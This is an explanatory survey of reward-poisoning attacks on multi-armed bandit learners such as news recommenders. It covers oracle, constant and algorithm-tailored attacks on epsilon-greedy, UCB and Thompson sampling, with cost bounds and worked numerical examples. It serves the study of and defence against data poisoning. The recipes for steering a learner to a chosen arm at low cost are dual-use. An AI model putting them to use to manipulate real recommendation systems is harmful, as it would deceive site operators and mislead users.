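# Attacks on learning systems with and without knowledge of the victim's algorithm: generality against cost

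## Bandit learners, attackers and what an attack costs

Many computer systems learn from how people react to them. A news site shows an article, records whether the reader clicked, and shifts its later choices towards articles that draw clicks. Shops, search engines and advertising networks work in a similar way. Someone who can alter this feedback, by faking clicks or tampering with the records before they reach the learning program, can train the system to prefer an option the attacker chooses, without touching its code. Computer scientists call this reward poisoning, a form of data poisoning.

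An algorithm-specific attack relies on the victim's particular learning rule, so the attacker has to know which algorithm the victim runs. An algorithm-agnostic attack is guaranteed to work against every learner in a broad class, such as all learners that meet a certain standard of performance. The general attack sometimes costs more, as one would expect, but not always. The two are simplest to compare in the multi-armed bandit, a model of learning from feedback in which both the learner's performance and the attacker's cost are easy to write down.

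### The bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as its first example. The site has K articles, and each article is an arm. In each of T rounds, a reader arrives, and the site shows one article and observes a reward for it. The site never learns how that reader would have reacted to the other articles. Each arm has a fixed mean reward, which the site does not know at the start. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) modelled the front page of Yahoo! in a similar way, but also took account of who the reader is. It counted a click as a reward of 1 and no click as 0, so an article's mean reward was its click-through rate.

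The learner has to try all the arms to find out which is best, and every round it spends on a poor arm costs it reward. Regret measures this loss. It is the reward the learner would have expected from playing the best arm in all T rounds, minus the expected reward of the arms it actually played:

R(T) = T × (best mean) − (sum over rounds of the mean of the arm played).

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, while a no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, a no-regret learner's regret is 10,000 if it grows as T^(2/3), 1,000 if it grows as √T, and about 14 if it grows as log T.

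Three learners come up again and again in work on attacks:

- Epsilon-greedy plays the arm with the highest average reward so far, except that with a small probability it picks an arm at random. The probability usually shrinks as the rounds go by.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest total. The bonus is large for arms with few plays and shrinks as the data accumulate, so an arm gets its turn either because it looks good or because the learner knows little about it.
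- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one plausible value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw.

A good learner such as UCB keeps playing a poor arm for a while, because telling two means apart takes more observations the closer they are. The number of times UCB plays an inferior arm over T rounds is of order log T divided by the square of the gap between that arm's mean and the best arm's, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of plays. The same relation determines the attack cost.

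### The attack protocol

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) sets out the protocol that most later work follows. The attacker sits between the learner and the environment, which generates the true rewards. The attacker has a target arm, usually not the best one, such as an article readers do not much like. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner picks an arm.
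2. The environment produces the true reward for that arm.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the true reward, and decides how much to subtract or add. The amount may be zero.
4. The learner receives the altered reward and updates its estimates, unaware that anyone has intervened.

Jun and colleagues had large commercial systems in mind, where one component chooses the article, another matches the reader's response to that choice, and a third updates the policy. An intruder could change a number at each hand-over. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) also consider a site that collects rewards all day and updates overnight, so the attacker can rewrite the whole day's data at once. In the round-by-round version, the attacker must decide immediately, without knowing which arms the learner will pick next.

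The attack cost is the sum of the sizes of all the changes over the T rounds, so ten changes of 0.1 cost as much as one change of 1. A successful attack makes the learner play the target T − o(T) times at a total cost of o(T), where o(T) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible relative to T as T grows. The definition limits the cost because an attacker could otherwise rewrite every reward. Under a successful attack, the average change per round tends to zero while the learner still shows the attacker's article to nearly everyone.

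### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know the learner's algorithm, the environment, both, or neither. In a bandit problem, knowing the environment means knowing the mean reward of each arm. Someone inside a publishing company could have years of data on which articles readers like but not know what software picks them, while a former engineer could know the software but lack the data.

An attacker may also know the learner's regret rate without knowing its algorithm, since many algorithms share the same rate. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, design attacks for someone who knows neither the algorithm nor the rewards in advance, but who has an upper bound on the power of T at which the learner's regret grows.

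Papers use "black-box" for ignorance of any of these, so readers can't infer much from the label alone. In work on recommender systems, it usually means that the attacker does not know the algorithm. The black-box attacker in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) designs fake users to fool one type of recommender, but the site runs another. In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the black-box attacker knows nothing about the model but has the record of users' interactions with the site.

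In reinforcement learning, where a choice also changes the situation the learner faces next, "black-box" more often means that the attacker doesn't know the environment. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, use it for an attacker who must first estimate the environment, and their definition of a vulnerable environment already covers any no-regret learner. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, compare white-box with black-box attacks, and in both, the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes the attacker knows neither the environment nor the algorithm. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, also withhold the numbers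 in the learner's performance guarantee. They define "white-box" as full knowledge of the environment and the learner, yet the white-box attack they use as a benchmark works whatever algorithm the learner runs.

Comparisons between black-box and white-box attacks often measure only the value of knowing the environment. A paper can therefore show that a black-box attack nearly matches a white-box one without showing anything about the value of knowing the victim's algorithm.

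### The oracle attack

Suppose the attacker knows every mean reward and nothing at all about the algorithm. Jun and colleagues show that this attacker has an easy job. Write μ(i) for the mean reward of arm i. The gap of arm i is μ(i) − μ(target), the amount by which it beats the target. Their oracle attack leaves the reward alone whenever the learner plays the target. Whenever the learner plays another arm i, the attacker subtracts that arm's gap plus a small margin ε:

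amount subtracted = max(μ(i) − μ(target) + ε, 0).

The maximum with zero only matters for arms that already trail the target by at least ε, which need no lowering.

After this change, every other arm appears to the learner to have a mean at least ε below the target's. The learner cannot detect the attack from its rewards, because it sees only the rewards of the arms it plays, and these are exactly what it would see in an unattacked environment whose means really were that low. Ma and Zhou base their own attacks on this kind of equivalence. The learner's regret guarantee therefore still holds, but with respect to the altered environment, where the target is the best arm.

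The rest is arithmetic. In the altered environment each play of a non-target arm adds at least ε to the regret. If the guarantee limits total regret to R(T), the learner can play non-target arms at most R(T)/ε times. The attacker pays only in those rounds, and never more than the largest gap plus ε in any one of them. Hence, in expectation,

total cost ≤ (largest gap + ε) × R(T)/ε.

For a no-regret learner, the right-hand side and the number of rounds in which the learner doesn't choose the target arm both grow more slowly than T, so the attack meets both criteria for success. In Proposition 1 of Jun and colleagues, which covers learners with regret of order log T, the cost is of order log T times the sum, over the non-target arms, of the amounts subtracted.

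This argument doesn't depend on how the learner chooses arms. The attacker needs the regret rate only to predict the attack cost, not to carry out the attack. The bound is also awkward for designers, because a learner with a smaller R(T) has a lower attack cost. The faster it converges on the best arm, the sooner an attacker can steer it to the target. To resist the oracle attack, a learner would have to keep playing arms that look worse than another, and it would then do badly in an unattacked environment with the same means as it sees under attack.

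The attack's weakness is that the attacker must know the mean rewards. Jun and colleagues call it impractical for that reason and use it as a baseline for judging attackers who must estimate the gaps as they go. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a paper on defences, uses it as one of four attacks in its experiments, assuming that the adversary knows the problem instance in full.

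### Why not raise the target?

An attacker could instead leave the other arms alone and add enough to the target's reward to make it the highest. This makes the target look best just as surely, and the learner settles on it. But the attacker then has to add to the reward every time the learner plays the target, which is in nearly every round if the attack succeeds. If the target's reward starts d below the best arm's, the total cost is about (d + ε) × T. This is linear in T, so the attack fails the second half of the test for success.

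Ceasing to inflate the target arm's rewards after a while would not help for long, because the arm's average would fall back towards its true value as unaltered rewards came in. Lowering the other arms' rewards avoids this problem, since the learner soon stops playing those arms and the attacker no longer has to alter rewards. Rangi and colleagues give the same reason for leaving the target's rewards untouched in reinforcement learning.

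All this assumes that rewards are unbounded, so the attacker can lower the other arms' rewards as far as necessary. Real clicks are 0 or 1, and when rewards have a lower bound, the attacker may have to raise the target arm's own rewards to make it look best if it is unpopular enough.

### The constant attack

An attacker who does not know the gaps might try a cruder version of the oracle attack, subtracting the same constant A from the reward whenever the learner plays any arm but the target. Proposition 2 of Jun and colleagues shows that, against learners with regret of order log T, this attack succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap, and its cost is then of order A log T.

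If A is larger than every gap, the target becomes the best arm and the argument for the oracle attack applies unchanged. If A is smaller than the largest gap, at least one arm still beats the target after the subtraction, and the learner settles on such an arm. The attack then fails, and its cost grows linearly with T for as long as it continues, because the learner plays a non-target arm in almost every round and each of those rounds adds A to the total.

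Jun and colleagues tried the constant attack in a small simulation with two arms, whose rewards had means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The target was the weaker arm, so the gap was 1. They ran epsilon-greedy and UCB for 10,000 rounds each. With A = 1.2, both learners played the target in nearly every round. They also tried A = 0.8, which by the proposition is too small because it is below the gap. The simulations also support the case against raising the target's rewards. The cost of doing so grew linearly with the number of rounds, while the cost of lowering the other arm's rewards grew logarithmically.

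Liu and Shroff refine the attack by allowing a different constant for each arm. Each constant must exceed that arm's gap, and the cost is of order log T times the sum of the constants. This helps an attacker who knows roughly how popular each article is, but the attacker must still overestimate the gap for every arm that beats the target.

### A worked example

Take a news site with three articles. To keep clear of the limits on clicks, suppose the site scores each visit with a number that can take any value, reflecting how much the reader seemed to enjoy the article. The mean scores are 0.8 for article 1, 0.5 for article 2 and 0.3 for article 3, which is the target. The gaps are therefore 0.5 and 0.2. The site runs a UCB-like learner for 100,000 rounds, and each article that looks inferior gets log T divided by the square of its apparent distance from the best. (The constant in front is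 set to 1 here for simplicity; log T is about 11.5.)

| Attack | Means the learner sees (articles 1, 2, 3) | Rounds showing the target | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | about 46 | 0 |
| Oracle, margin 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | about 97,700 | about 1,040 |
| Raise the target by 0.6 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | about 98,800 | about 59,300 |
| Constant, A = 0.6 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 | about 98,800 | about 730 |
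| Constant, A = 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | about 1,150 | about 39,500 |

The oracle attacker subtracts 0.6 from article 1's reward and 0.3 from article 2's each time the learner shows them, which leaves both 0.1 below the target. The learner then shows each about 1,150 times before it almost stops showing them, so the attack costs about 1,150 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 1,035. Raising the target's reward instead gets the target shown about as often but costs nearly sixty times as much, and the difference grows with time. Over ten million rounds, the oracle attack would cost about 1,450 and raising the target's reward about six million.

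With the constant of 0.4, the attack narrowly fails but still has a high cost. The constant is twice the gap of article 2, but article 1 still leads the target by 0.1, so the site shows the wrong article while the attacker incurs a cost of 0.4 a round.

More surprisingly, the constant attack of 0.6 has a lower total cost than the oracle attack, even though it subtracts twice as much as necessary from article 2. The extra subtraction makes article 2 look so bad that the learner shows it only about 70 times instead of 1,150. Jun and colleagues describe a constant well above some of the gaps as an unnecessary cost, and this is true for some learners, such as epsilon-greedy, which explores at random on a schedule that doesn't depend on how bad an arm looks. Once the target leads, the other two articles each get roughly n rounds, however far they are from the target. The oracle attack then costs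 0.9n and the constant attack 1.2n, a third more.

Whether overshooting lowers the cost thus depends on the learner, even though both attacks work without any knowledge of it. Jun and colleagues calculate the margin by which an oracle attacker should overshoot against a near-optimal learner such as UCB when the horizon T is known in advance. The best margin grows in proportion to √(log T) and reduces the attack's cost from order log T to order K√(log T). To choose this margin, an attacker must know how quickly the learner gives up on an arm that looks bad.

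## Attacks written for UCB and epsilon-greedy

Jun and colleagues also designed two attacks, one against epsilon-greedy and one against UCB, for an attacker who, unlike the oracle attacker, knows the learner's algorithm but not the mean rewards. The attacker estimates the means from the rewards it observes, and the cost grows as log T, as it does for the oracle attack on a learner with logarithmic regret. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) then proved that an attacker can keep the cost well below log T against UCB, but that no attacker can do so against epsilon-greedy.

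### Holding an average down

Epsilon-greedy and UCB both track how often they have played each arm and its average reward. Jun and colleagues' attacker does not change the target arm's rewards. When the learner plays any other arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that arm's average below the target arm's by a chosen margin, or nothing if the average is already low enough.

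The attacker needs a margin because the target's average is itself only an estimate. A few lucky rewards early on can make the target look better than it is, and when the luck runs out its average may drop below the averages that the attacker had pushed beneath it. A standard result limits how far this can go. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of an arm's true rewards after n plays lies within β(n) of its mean, for all arms and all n at once, where

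β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) × log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) ).

Here σ measures the noise in a single reward (its standard deviation, if rewards are normally distributed). Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker and the learner both know σ. The attacker chooses δ, the acceptable risk of failure. As n grows, β(n) shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

After n plays, the target arm's average is at most β(n) above its true mean, and later it will be at most slightly less than β(n) below that mean, so it can fall by at most 2β(n). If the attacker pushes another arm's average 2β(n) below the target's, it stays below at least until the learner next plays that other arm.

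### Epsilon-greedy

Against epsilon-greedy, the margin is only 2β(n). This margin keeps the target's average the highest from the start, so the learner plays another arm only in its random rounds, when it is equally likely to choose any arm. The attacker can't prevent those plays and has to correct the arm's average after each one.

In an example with two arms, the better arm has mean 1 and the target has mean 0, with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the noise in individual rewards ignored. The learner plays the target once and then the better arm. The margin 2β(1) is 0.62, so the attacker subtracts 1.62. If the learner next picks the better arm at random after 48 plays of the target, the margin is 0.145. The subtractions over the two plays must then total 2 × 1.145 = 2.29, so the attacker subtracts only another 0.67. If the learner picks the better arm at random a third time, after 1,000 plays of the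 target, the margin is 0.04, the required total is 3.12, and the attacker subtracts another 0.83.

The total subtracted from an arm is therefore its number of plays times the sum of its gap and the current margin, give or take the noise. As the margin shrinks, the attacker ends up paying about one gap per random play. Jun and colleagues assume that the learner explores with probability cK/t in round t, where c is a constant, so each arm's share is c/t. Over T rounds this adds up to about c log T plays per arm. The cost is then of order

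(sum of the gaps) × log T + σK√(log T),

leaving out factors of order log log T. The first term dominates in the long run.

The attacker doesn't need to know c or anything else about the exploration schedule, which only determines how much the attacker must change the rewards in total. The attack does rely on the learner choosing the arm with the highest average reward whenever it isn't exploring. In one of Jun and colleagues' simulations, with the gap and σ both set to 0.1, epsilon-greedy played the inferior target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it.

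### UCB

The same margin would not be enough against UCB, because UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the bonus at round t for an arm played n times is 3σ√(log t / n), which grows slowly while the arm is not played. If the attacker pushed an arm's average only just below the target's, the bonus would soon lead the learner to play that arm again, and the proof would guarantee only that the arm is played no more often than the target.

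The attacker therefore adds a second margin, Δ₀, and pushes the average to 2β(n) + Δ₀ below the target's. UCB can then return to an arm with n plays only when its bonus exceeds Δ₀:

3σ√(log t / n) > Δ₀, which means n < 9σ² log t / Δ₀².

After about 9σ² log T / Δ₀² plays of the arm, the learner stops playing it for the rest of the run. On each of those plays, the attacker changes the reward by roughly the gap plus Δ₀. For any fixed Δ₀, the total change therefore grows as log T, as it does against epsilon-greedy.

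The logarithms have different origins, however. Epsilon-greedy makes about c log T random plays of each arm whatever rewards it sees, while the number of times UCB returns to an arm depends on how bad the arm looks, which the attacker controls. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that if an arm has n plays and its average is m below the target's, after allowing for 2β, UCB does not play it again until at least round exp(nm²/(9σ²)), so doubling m quadruples the exponent.

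The epsilon-greedy attack is the UCB attack with Δ₀ = 0. To set Δ₀ well against UCB, an attacker needs to know the form of the bonus. In simulations by Jun and colleagues, the cost of attacking UCB fell as Δ₀ rose. Most of the cost came near the beginning, when a few large subtractions kept the learner from playing the better arm for a long time. In one run of ten million rounds, UCB played the target in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it played the target in only 156.

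### When the attacker knows the horizon

The best Δ₀ depends on how long the attack has to last. Theorem 2 of Jun and colleagues gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Write N = 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀² for the largest number of times that UCB plays any one non-target arm. Then

total cost ≤ N × (sum over non-target arms of gap + Δ₀) + σ(K − 1)√(32 N log(π²KN²/(3δ))).

The first term pays for the gaps and the extra margin, and the second allows for noise.

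For the two arms above and T = 100,000, log T is 11.5. With Δ₀ = σ = 0.1, N comes to 105.6. The first term is 105.6 × 1.1 = 116.2 and the second is 21.9, which makes 138.1. Wider margins give much lower bounds:

| Margin Δ₀ | Most plays of the better arm | Bound on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 105.6 | 138.1 |
| σ√(log T) = 0.34 | 11 | 20.6 |
| 3σ√(log T) = 1.02 | 3 | 8.7 |
| 10σ√(log T) = 3.39 | 2.1 | 11.2 |

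Widening the margin increases the change in reward needed on each play in proportion to Δ₀, but the number of plays falls with the square of Δ₀, so the total change falls. Once the learner plays the arm only two or three times, widening the margin further no longer helps, because N cannot fall below 2. The last row suggests that the excess margin adds little to the total, so an attacker who has to guess Δ₀ should guess high.

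With Δ₀ proportional to σ√(log T), the attack cost is of order Kσ√(log T). Each gap still adds to the cost, but only a few times, however long the attack lasts. Raising the horizon from 100,000 rounds to ten million raises the bound from 138 to 188 for Δ₀ = σ, but only from 8.7 to 9.2 for Δ₀ = 3σ√(log T).

In an early version of their paper, Jun and colleagues say that an algorithm-specific attack can beat the oracle attack, which works against any algorithm, when the horizon is known. In the published version, they drop this claim and say that the two attacks' costs match up to factors of order log log T. The first claim is right if the oracle attacker keeps a fixed margin ε, because the attack's cost against UCB is then of order log T, which is higher than the tailored attack's. The second is right if the attacker widens ε to suit UCB and the horizon, as in the previous section, because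 both attacks then have a cost of order K√(log T).

A wrong guess about the learner raises the cost, though. If an attacker uses a margin of 3σ√(log T) against an epsilon-greedy learner, the number of random plays stays the same but each costs an extra 3σ√(log T), so the total grows as (log T)^1.5. In the example, with c = 1, the cost would roughly double, from about 12 to about 23. Using the narrow margin of σ against UCB is a worse mistake, since it raises the bound from 8.7 to 138. The saving therefore comes from knowing the algorithm rather than the mean rewards, since the attacker of Jun and colleagues gets it without knowing them.

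### Margins that grow

Many systems have no fixed end date, so an attacker may not know T, the total number of rounds. The early version of Jun and colleagues' paper left open whether such an attacker could alter the rewards as little as one who knows T. Zuo showed that a small change to the attack makes this possible.

Zuo points out that if T is known, altering one reward per non-target arm is enough. UCB begins by playing every arm once, and the attacker alters the reward from each non-target arm's first play so that the arm's average is a little more than 3σ√(log T) below the target's. The bonus of an arm with one play never exceeds 3σ√(log T) before round T, so UCB does not play those arms again.

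If T is unknown, no single push is sure to last, so Zuo's attacker pushes harder each time. In the final version of the attack, in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, the margin after an arm's nth play is 2β + 3σeⁿ, where e is about 2.718. For UCB to return to the arm, the bonus has to exceed the margin, and the bonus is never more than 3σ√(log t). So the learner can return only while

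eⁿ < √(log t), which means n < ½ log log t.

Hence UCB plays each non-target arm at most ½ log log t times, rounded up. This function hardly grows at all. It allows two plays in a million rounds and three in 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. (In the first version of the paper the margin grew by a factor of only 1.1 per play, which would allow up to 14 plays in a million rounds.)

The attack cost follows from the same calculation. The margin exceeds the required value by at most one step, a factor of e, so it stays below about 3eσ√(log T). Multiplying this by the small number of plays and adding the gaps gives a total cost of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps, again leaving out log log factors. Those factors arise because the attacker doesn't know when the game ends.

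In the two-armed example, the first push has to total 2.44 to cover the gap of 1, an allowance of 0.62 for noise, and a first margin of 3 × 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.82. Ignoring noise, the better arm then trails the target by 1.44, and UCB's bonus for an arm with one play doesn't reach 1.44 until about round ten billion. Over any shorter horizon, the attacker needs to alter only one reward.

Zuo ran the attack for a million rounds on two arms, varying the gap and the noise, with an attack by Jun and colleagues as the baseline. These are the costs for a gap of 1:

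| Attack | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, on UCB | 129.4 | 241.7 | 367.6 |
| Zuo, on UCB | 2.4 | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| Zuo, on Thompson sampling | 13.9 | 19.7 | 25.0 |

The effect of the gap is just as clear. With σ = 0.1, increasing the gap from 0.1 to 2 raised the baseline's cost from 23.6 to 247.3 and the cost of Zuo's attack on UCB from 1.3 to 3.6. The baseline attacker incurred the cost of the gap repeatedly, while Zuo's incurred it only once or twice.

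Jun and colleagues' attack could have achieved a lower cost than this baseline, though. For a million rounds, with σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, their Theorem 2 with Δ₀ = 3σ√(log T) bounds the attack cost at about 9. A cost of 129.4 must come from a much narrower margin. The table therefore compares a narrow fixed margin with a growing one, and an attacker who knew the horizon would have come far closer to Zuo's result.

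The total size of the changes also doesn't show that large early changes can make an attack easier to detect. The tailored attacks subtract a lot from an arm's rewards at first and less, or nothing, afterwards, whereas the oracle attack subtracts the same amount every time. In the example, UCB would receive one reward of about −1.4 from an arm whose rewards are normally about 1. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) shows that a test of homogeneity, which checks whether an arm's rewards behave the same way throughout, easily detects existing attacks on epsilon-greedy and on UCB1, a standard form of UCB.

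### Thompson sampling

In the first version of his paper, Zuo suggested that UCB might be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as epsilon-greedy. In the later version, Thompson sampling, which is also randomised, turns out to be about as vulnerable as UCB.

The Thompson sampler that Zuo attacks draws from a normal distribution centred on each arm's average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n after n plays. A bad arm can get a lucky draw, but the luckiest of T draws is typically only about √(2 log T) standard deviations above the centre. If the attacker pushes the arm's average further down than that, the learner will probably never pick the arm again. The attack therefore has the same form as the one on UCB, with a margin that includes a term 4eⁿ. Both attacks limit each non-target arm to about ½ log log T plays and have a cost of order K√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps.

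UCB's bonus is proportional to σ, so the push needed to attack it is too. The spread of the Thompson sampler's draws is 1/√n however noisy the rewards are. As the table shows, attacking the Thompson sampler therefore takes a larger push than attacking UCB when σ is 0.1, and a somewhat smaller one when σ is 2.

### The least an attacker can pay

Zuo also proved that no attack can do substantially better. His lower bounds are for two arms with normally distributed rewards, where the target is the worse arm, and they hold even if the attacker knows T.

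Against UCB, consider the last round in which the learner plays the target. If the attack has worked, this round comes late, and the target has had so many plays that its bonus is close to zero. For the learner to choose the target, the better arm's average plus its bonus must be lower than the target's average. Suppose the better arm has had n plays. The attacker must have pulled its average down by about the gap plus 3σ√(log T / n), and moving an average of n rewards by some amount costs n times that amount. The total is about

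n × gap + 3σ√(n log T).

Both terms increase with n, so the smallest possible attack has n = 1 and still requires changing rewards by a total of about gap + 3σ√(log T). Raising the target's rewards instead doesn't help, because its average covers nearly T plays and moving it requires a far larger total change.

The rigorous version allows for noise and has a smaller constant. If the attack cost is less than gap + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1 and T is large enough, then with probability 0.9 UCB plays the better arm in more than one round in 26. For the example with T = 100,000, that minimum is only 0.07, so the theorem is little help in estimating what a particular attack must cost. But it does show that the cost of a successful attack on UCB must grow at least as fast as √(log T), and the cost of Zuo's attack is within log log factors of that rate.

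For epsilon-greedy, the argument starts from the last round in which the learner plays the target because it has the higher average. By then, random exploration, which the attacker can't influence, has given the better arm at least ½c log T plays, with high probability. For the target to have the higher average, the attacker must have removed nearly the whole gap, on average, from each of the better arm's rewards. Zuo shows that an attacker who changes the rewards by less than c × gap × log T / 6 in total fails: with probability 0.8, the learner plays the better arm in more than a quarter of all rounds. The epsilon-greedy attack of Jun and colleagues is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

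Thompson sampling again behaves like UCB. If the attacker subtracts no more than gap + 0.1√(log T) in total, the better arm keeps at least a T^(−0.1) chance of getting the highest draw in each round of the first half of the game. Over that many rounds, this leads to at least T^0.8 plays. The true rewards from these plays dilute the attacker's subtractions until the better arm is played in about four rounds in ten.

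### Why forced exploration costs more to attack

UCB and Thompson sampling adjust how much they explore based on the rewards they have observed. This makes them efficient, because they spend few rounds on arms that look bad. It also helps an attacker who makes the best arm look bad at the start, because the learner then stops collecting the rewards that would correct its mistake. Epsilon-greedy explores on a schedule that doesn't depend on rewards, so it keeps returning to the best arm, and the attacker has to cancel the true reward from each visit.

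Exploration that the attacker can't stop raises the cost of an attack. Randomness alone doesn't give this protection, since Thompson sampling is random in every round and still lacks it.

This ranking compares growth rates, and it can reverse in particular cases. Over a million rounds with c = 1, attacking epsilon-greedy takes a total reward change of roughly 14 gaps. Attacking UCB with a single push takes one gap plus 3σ√(log T), or about 11σ. UCB therefore takes less to attack only if the gap is more than about 0.9σ. If two articles have nearly the same appeal and readers' reactions vary a lot, epsilon-greedy would take less to attack at any realistic horizon.

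The difference between these learners also limits what can be proved about all of them at once. Zeng and colleagues prove a general result for any learner that plays an arm only a limited number of further times once its average stays below another's. This includes UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. The general attacker must allow for those further plays, but an attacker targeting UCB in particular can prevent them entirely by pushing the arm's average a little lower. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generality and sharpness.

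### Rewards with a floor

All the √(log T) results require the attacker to push an arm's average reward down as far as necessary, which is impossible with bounded rewards such as clicks or star ratings. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study UCB when every reward, altered or not, has to lie between 0 and 1. Their version of UCB gives an arm that has been played n times by round t a bonus of √(8 log t / n). Even if the attacker reduces an arm's average to 0 and the target's average is 1, the learner will return to the non-target arm as long as that arm's bonus is clearly above 1, which holds until it has been played roughly 8 log t times.

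Rangi and colleagues prove the weaker result that, for large enough t, UCB has played every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it has received. An attacker whose total changes grow more slowly than log T therefore cannot ruin UCB. When rewards have a lower bound, the bonus forces UCB to keep exploring, so it no longer has the weakness that Zuo's attack exploits.

The floor matters even more when the target's mean reward is close to it. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attacker who adds fake records to UCB's data before the learner starts. If the target's mean is at or very near the floor, the attack that uses the fewest fake records to make UCB choose the target in every later round needs on the order of T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3) of them. Two-thirds of these records inflate the target's rewards, which an attacker would never do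 if there were no floor.

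## One attack for any learner with logarithmic regret

The tailored attacks keep their cost low by exploiting how a particular learner explores. An attacker outside the company may not know which algorithm the site runs or what the mean rewards are. Liu and Shroff designed an attack for this case, called ACE ("adaptive attack by constant estimation"). They claim it succeeds against any bandit algorithm with regret of order log T. The attack works in their simulations, but the proof has a gap, and the claimed logarithmic cost is wrong for UCB.

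### How ACE chooses the subtraction

ACE imitates the oracle attack, with estimates in place of the true gaps. The attacker sees each reward before altering it, so it can keep its own record of honest averages, which the learner never gets to see. When the learner plays the target, the attacker does nothing. When the learner plays another arm i, the attacker subtracts

max( avg(i) − avg(target) + β(n_i) + β(n_target), 0 ),

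where avg is the average of an arm's true rewards so far, including the current one, n is its number of plays, and β(n) is the same confidence width as in the tailored attacks. The two widths make the estimate deliberately pessimistic. If each average is within its width of the true mean, the subtraction is at least as large as the true gap.

Take the two-armed example again, with means of 1 and 0, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Suppose the learner has just played the better arm for the tenth time and received a true reward of 0.95. The ten true rewards average 1.03, and 1,000 plays of the target average 0.02. The widths are β(10) = 0.138 and β(1,000) = 0.019, so the attacker subtracts

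1.03 − 0.02 + 0.138 + 0.019 = 1.167,

and the learner receives −0.22 instead of 0.95. The true gap is 1, so the attacker has subtracted 0.167 more than it takes to make the arms equal.

The formula does not use the learner's rule, its exploration schedule or the horizon. The attacker still needs to know σ, as the tailored attackers do, and it needs at least one reward from the target before it can estimate anything.

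The ACE attacker subtracts at least the gap every time the learner plays a better arm, no matter how low earlier subtractions have pushed that arm's average. The tailored attackers may not need to subtract anything more after a large early subtraction.

### Theorem 4

Theorem 4 of Liu and Shroff assumes a learner whose regret is of order log T with probability at least 1 − δ. It states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, ACE makes the learner play the target T − o(T) times at a total cost of order

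(sum over non-target arms of gap + 4β(1)) × log T,

where arms already worse than the target count as having a gap of zero. One δ covers the risk that the attacker's estimates go wrong and the other the risk that the learner performs badly by chance.

The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within its confidence width of the true mean for the whole run. Each subtraction is then at least the gap and at most the gap plus twice the sum of the two widths. The proof then shows that a learner facing these rewards plays each non-target arm only about log T times. Multiplying this count by the largest possible subtraction bounds the attack's cost.

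In the example, 4β(1) is 1.25, so the theorem allows 2.25 per play for a gap of 1. Liu and Shroff describe the excess over the oracle attack as a bounded additive term, but it is multiplied by log T, so it grows with the horizon. The allowance is generous, though, because the widths shrink as plays accumulate. Over the first 100 plays of the better arm, β(n) adds up to only about 8.6, while the theorem allows an excess of 125. If the number of plays really were of order log T, ACE would change the rewards by little more than one gap per play.

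### ACE against the tailored attacks

Liu and Shroff compared ACE with the two attacks of Jun and colleagues in simulation. The target arm had a mean of 0, and the only other arm had a mean equal to the gap, which they varied. The noise was normal with σ = 0.1, and δ was 0.05. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and they averaged the attack cost over 100 runs.

ACE had a slightly higher attack cost than the tailored attack against epsilon-greedy and a much higher one against UCB. The paper reports these differences as curves and in words, without giving numbers for the final costs. ACE also made Thompson sampling settle on the target, but no tailored round-by-round attack on Thompson sampling existed at the time for comparison. Among the three learners, UCB required the highest attack cost from ACE.

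The epsilon-greedy result can be reproduced by hand. The learner explored with probability 1/t, so it picked the better arm at random about six times in 100,000 rounds. Any successful attacker has to cancel a gap of 1 each time, for a total of about 6. The widths for the better arm add about 1.3 over those six plays, and the target's widths add a little more. Knowing the algorithm can't reduce the attack cost much here because the learner's random plays account for nearly all of it.

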